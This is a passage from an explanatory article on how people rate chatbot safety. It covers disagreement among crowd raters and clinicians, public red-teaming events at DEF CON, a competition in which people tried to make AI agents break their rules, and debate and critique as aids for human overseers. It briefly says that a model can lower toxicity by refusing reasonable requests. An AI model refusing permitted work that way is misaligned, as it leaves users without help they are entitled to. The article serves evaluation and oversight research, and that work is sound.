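In 27.5% of the remaining disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. These made up about one in twenty of all comparisons between two clinicians. Bentley and colleagues suggest clarifying the definitions, particularly for whether a chatbot guided the user to human help, on which the clinicians disagreed 34% of the time.

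The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which develops this safety test. They practised together beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians from several organisations would probably agree less, at least until they had similar training.

### OpenAssistant's tags and an automatic detector

OpenAssistant's volunteers had much less guidance. Kilcher and colleagues compared the volunteers' tags with scores from Detoxify, a freely available program that detects toxic text, on 115,153 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Detoxify gives separate scores for six categories, including threats, insults and sexually explicit text. The researchers calculated how strongly these scores correlated with three of the volunteers' tags: "hate speech", "not appropriate" and "sexual content".

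Each tag correlated with at least one Detoxify category, and each category with at least one tag. Kilcher and colleagues take this as a sign of agreement between people and the detector, and as evidence of both the detector's abilities and its limits. But without independent reference labels, the comparison can't establish that either source is correct.

Volunteers and the detector could agree closely because they make the same mistakes, such as flagging slurs quoted to condemn them and missing politely expressed hatred. A weak correlation would be just as hard to interpret. Either the detector or the volunteers might have missed an insult that needs context, or the two might have been measuring different things. The last problem is especially likely with "not appropriate", which OpenAssistant defined partly as a missing request. To validate either source, the organisers could have asked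 speakers of each language, including members of the groups concerned, to label a random sample of messages without seeing the volunteers' tags or Detoxify's scores.

### Offence and the DICES dataset

Three ratings per message can be too few to show which groups of raters object. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports far more ratings per conversation, for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the USA and India. In the other part, 123 raters in the USA all judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

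These raters were paid contractors, recruited to include people of different genders, ages and ethnic groups. With 104 ratings, the margin of error for the share who call a conversation unsafe is at most about 10 percentage points. For one group of 25 people, it can reach about 20 points.

DICES raters looked for content that could cause immediate injury, but also for unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and endorsements of products or celebrities. A "yes" to any question made the overall rating "unsafe". Raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations. If a rater wrongly said "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, they would rate 28% of faultless conversations "unsafe" (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The dataset also contains the answers to each question, which are a better source for anyone studying offence alone.

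Specialists at Google who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations labelled the same 350 conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in the other 4% the reverse happened.

Part of this difference comes from the majority rule. If 45 of the 104 raters find a conversation unsafe, the majority label is still "safe". One specialist chose the expert label and a group of five then verified it, so their judgments weren't fully independent. People who check an existing label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

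*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Overall, 61 raters called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans made Black raters more sensitive to the reference.

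The gap of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points because there were only 23 Black and 25 White raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap doesn't represent the typical difference between the groups.

Across all 1,340 conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect on ratings once the analysis accounted for other characteristics, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a graph caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

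Homan and colleagues identified unreliable raters partly by how often they disagreed with others. They inspected each person's answers before excluding them, which reduces the risk of discarding an uncommon but sincere view. An organiser who excluded such raters automatically could remove people the dataset was meant to include.

Differences between groups also appear in more recent ratings of model answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, paid 1,095 people in the USA and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. In 85.3% of cases, people gave the same answer different scores on a five-point scale. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, according to a regression that accounted for other characteristics.

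But alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 among women and the same among men. If gender explained most of the disagreement, people of the same gender would agree much more than this. An organiser who balanced the numbers of men and women would still face large disagreements within each group.

### Disagreement as error or as information

There are good reasons to let experts decide. Users can't follow rules that change with the reviewer. The people who maintain a policy know its exceptions, have seen more borderline cases and can apply it consistently. In DICES, 30% of all conversations were rated unsafe by the specialists but safe by a majority of the crowd, so relying on the crowd could leave real problems in place.

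The opposing argument is that a specialist who helped write a rule can judge well whether an answer broke it, but has no special authority on whether the answer humiliates a group the specialist doesn't belong to. A small team may also share a background and miss the same references. Aroyo and colleagues therefore study differences between raters as diversity, without assuming they are bias to remove. They acknowledge that sincere disagreement is still hard to separate from mistakes and the effects of poorly designed questions.

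An organiser can collect evidence to decide which explanation fits a particular dispute.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The same people change their answers when they see the item again | Carelessness, or an item that is hard to judge |
| The dispute disappears after the organiser clarifies the instructions | An error in the task |
| Two policy experts disagree when they work separately | An unclear policy that needs a decision |
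| The objectors point out a meaning or fact that others missed | Information, even if only one person noticed it |
| New raters from the same group raise the same objection | A view that many people in the group share |

For the conversation about lynching, the organiser could explain the history to a new set of raters and ask them to explain their ratings. If raters who had chosen "safe" then changed their minds, they had probably not known the history. If they understood the reference but thought the chatbot had failed to recognise it, the dispute would be about how far that failure excuses its response. Knowing the history wouldn't settle this, so the organiser should keep both views and let whoever is responsible for the policy explain the decision.

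Training a model on these ratings also requires deciding how to handle disagreement between raters. Ali and colleagues compared several methods and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than using a majority vote. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all may also have given the models more training examples. A fairer test would hold the number of examples constant. Lower toxicity also isn't the only aim, since a model can achieve it by refusing reasonable requests.

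### When clinicians disagree

Qualified professionals can disagree about how dangerous an answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, including the severity and likelihood of harm. They discussed the scales and practised in a 90-minute session, and they didn't know which model had written each answer.

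The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was lowest, at 0.09, for how clearly an answer stated the chatbot's limits and highest, at 0.30, for active listening. It was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall correlation from 0.27 to 0.53, which would still be a weak basis for judging individual answers.

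The results are very different from those of Bentley and colleagues, although both studies used experienced clinicians and three ratings per item.

| | Bentley and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists from one company | Three psychiatrists with different specialities and approaches |
| What they rated | 90 simulated conversations | 360 single answers |
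| Rating method | 30 specific items leading to four categories | Eight five-point scales with written descriptions |
| Overall alpha | 0.77 | 0.15 |

Part of the gap probably comes from how specific the items were. Two people can usually agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, but "empathy" is more open to interpretation. The raters' shared employer, the longer conversations and the way the researchers combined different scales may also matter, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

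Interviews with the psychiatrists explain some of their disagreement. One first asked whether an answer could hurt the user and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Another gave more weight to whether the answer would encourage the user to seek help, since a cold but harmless answer might drive them away. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

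The psychiatrists disagreed most about how a chatbot should describe its limits. The third gave high scores only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The first was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. The first gave 170 answers a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2.

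Jafari and colleagues describe this disagreement as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. That may be true of the psychiatrists' opinions, but a project could still decide whether its rules require an explicit reminder, and psychiatrists who disagreed with the rule could still apply it consistently. Averaging one psychiatrist's 4 with another's 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

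They also disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Scores were on average 0.60 points from the raters' mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for ADHD. According to the paper's summary, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in its detailed results, disagreement was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations.

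The paper says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later says that higher harm scores mean more harm. The third psychiatrist averaged above 4.7 on both harm scales, so this person found the answers either nearly harmless or extremely harmful, depending on which description is correct. Anyone who reuses the dataset should check the original form before treating these scores as safety labels.

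Laypeople can be worse judges than clinicians, even though clinicians disagree with each other. In Kumar and colleagues' study of supportive messages written by people, experts considered some replies dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one paid crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

A short training session may not be enough for non-experts to agree with experts as closely as experts agree with each other. Freelancers with an hour of training rated one of the study's datasets. Their weighted kappa with the experts was 0.51 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. Volunteers with similar training could help find replies that need attention, but a clinician should decide whether a reply is safe for someone at risk.

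The choice of clinician can matter too. In Bentley and colleagues' study, a psychologist was the lone dissenter in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if all three raters had been equally likely to dissent. An organiser who could afford only one clinician per conversation would therefore have matched the majority more often by choosing a psychologist than by choosing at random.

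### Public red-teaming events

Some events invite the public to find unsafe behaviour as well as rate it. In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In its *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024), Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, reported more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, ranging from misinformation to human rights.

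Participants attempted set challenges and submitted conversations they thought had succeeded. Graders decided which submissions earned points, and the person with the most points won a powerful graphics card. This scoring encouraged people to attempt many challenges and find failures, but it gave no points for careful testing that found nothing wrong.

The share of successful conversations depends on the participants' skill, the difficulty of the challenges and how many attempts people abandoned, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter a fault. Comparing models also requires testing them with similar participants and challenges.

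*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes an event the following year that used a different reward. At DEF CON, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme paid cash to participants who showed that its public documentation needed more information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. This gave people a reason to support a general claim about the model instead of collecting isolated bad answers. But a developer's panel may be reluctant to accept a finding that would embarrass its employer, so outside graders should review some of its decisions.

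Larger competitions make human grading harder. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Spending one minute reading each attempt would take 30,000 hours, so software has to do much of the grading in events of this size. Its mistakes can affect both the participants' leaderboard and the models' results.

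Agreement between graders matters because a participant's reward and a model's reputation can depend on one decision. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded, even after reading the same conversation. An organiser could have two people separately grade 200 randomly chosen submissions, without seeing who submitted them or what the first grader decided. If they agreed on 85%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The sample should include rejected submissions, since checking only accepted ones would miss model failures that the first grader overlooked.

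### Helping non-experts judge difficult answers

When an organiser can't find enough experts, a language model may help volunteers notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. In one method, called debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person who doesn't know the correct one reads both arguments and decides. Because exposing the other side's mistakes helps a copy win, debate could help raters reject persuasive but wrong answers of the kind that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters.

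In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges to answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read and quote. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already had opinions. Debate improved people's accuracy by 10% overall compared with advice from a single AI system. The gain may be smaller partly because a single adviser can also provide useful evidence, which makes it a stronger baseline.

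In a simpler method, critique, one model writes an answer, another lists possible faults, and the volunteer checks the list. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested this on computer code. People working with a model's critiques found about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist. A person can therefore help by rejecting false criticisms, even when the model is better at finding faults.

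Safety ratings differ from these tests because they can depend on how much offence is acceptable, which a quotation can't settle in the way that a text or program can settle whether an argument is correct. A debate about whether dangerous instructions would work could also supply the missing details, so volunteers should use these aids only for material that is safe for them to see.

They also need to know how often the helper overlooks a problem. Bentley and colleagues had four language models apply the clinicians' form. One of them, GPT-4o, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. Yet the models recognised only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. A volunteer who assumed that anything the model didn't flag was safe would miss the rest.

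### Choosing which answers experts should see

Experts can read far fewer answers than volunteers, so many projects will want to send them only some. A project can send the answers that volunteers disagree about, but experts then won't see dangerous answers that every volunteer accepts. An organiser can reduce this risk by also sending every answer on certain high-stakes subjects.

Suppose three volunteers rate each of 10,000 answers, of which 300 are dangerous. Each volunteer has an 80% chance of flagging any of the 200 dangerous answers that are fairly obvious, but only a 10% chance of flagging any of the 100 that are subtle. Each also wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. Their errors are independent, and a majority vote decides whether an answer counts as dangerous unless an expert reads it.

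An expert takes four minutes to rate an answer and costs $100 an hour. High-stakes subjects, such as medicine doses and suicide, account for 1,000 answers, including 50 of the obviously dangerous answers and 80 of the subtly dangerous ones.

| Answers sent to an expert | Number | Cost of experts | Dangerous answers missed if experts are always right | Missed if experts recognise 90% of dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
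| None | 0 | $0 | 118 | 118 |
| Those on which volunteers disagree | 1,505 | $10,000 | 75 | 87 |
| Disputed answers and all high-stakes subjects | 2,336 | $15,600 | 16 | 37 |
| All | 10,000 | $66,700 | 0 | 30 |

Sending experts only the disputed answers misses 75 dangerous ones, including 73 subtle cases that all three volunteers passed. Also sending them the answers on high-stakes subjects costs another $5,600 and catches most of these, because it doesn't depend on a volunteer noticing a problem. If experts make mistakes too, having them read everything prevents only seven more misses and costs more than four times as much.

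The result depends heavily on which subjects are on the high-stakes list. If the list covered only 40 of the 100 subtle dangers, the combined rule would miss about 45 dangerous answers even if the experts made no mistakes. The organiser should therefore revise the list whenever experts find a danger outside it.

To look for such gaps, experts should also read a random sample of answers that no one flagged. Under the combined rule, about 7,600 unflagged answers would otherwise never reach an expert. If an expert read 400 of these and found nothing dangerous, that would rule out a very common problem, but as many as 57 dangerous answers could still plausibly remain.

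The project could also spend the money on a second expert. If two experts separately read the 2,336 answers, and the project rejected any that either considered dangerous, the number of dangerous answers missed would fall from 37 to 18. This would cost about $31,100, less than half the cost of having one expert read everything. The calculation assumes that the experts make independent mistakes, so the organiser should avoid choosing two people who have the same training and are likely to miss the same dangers.
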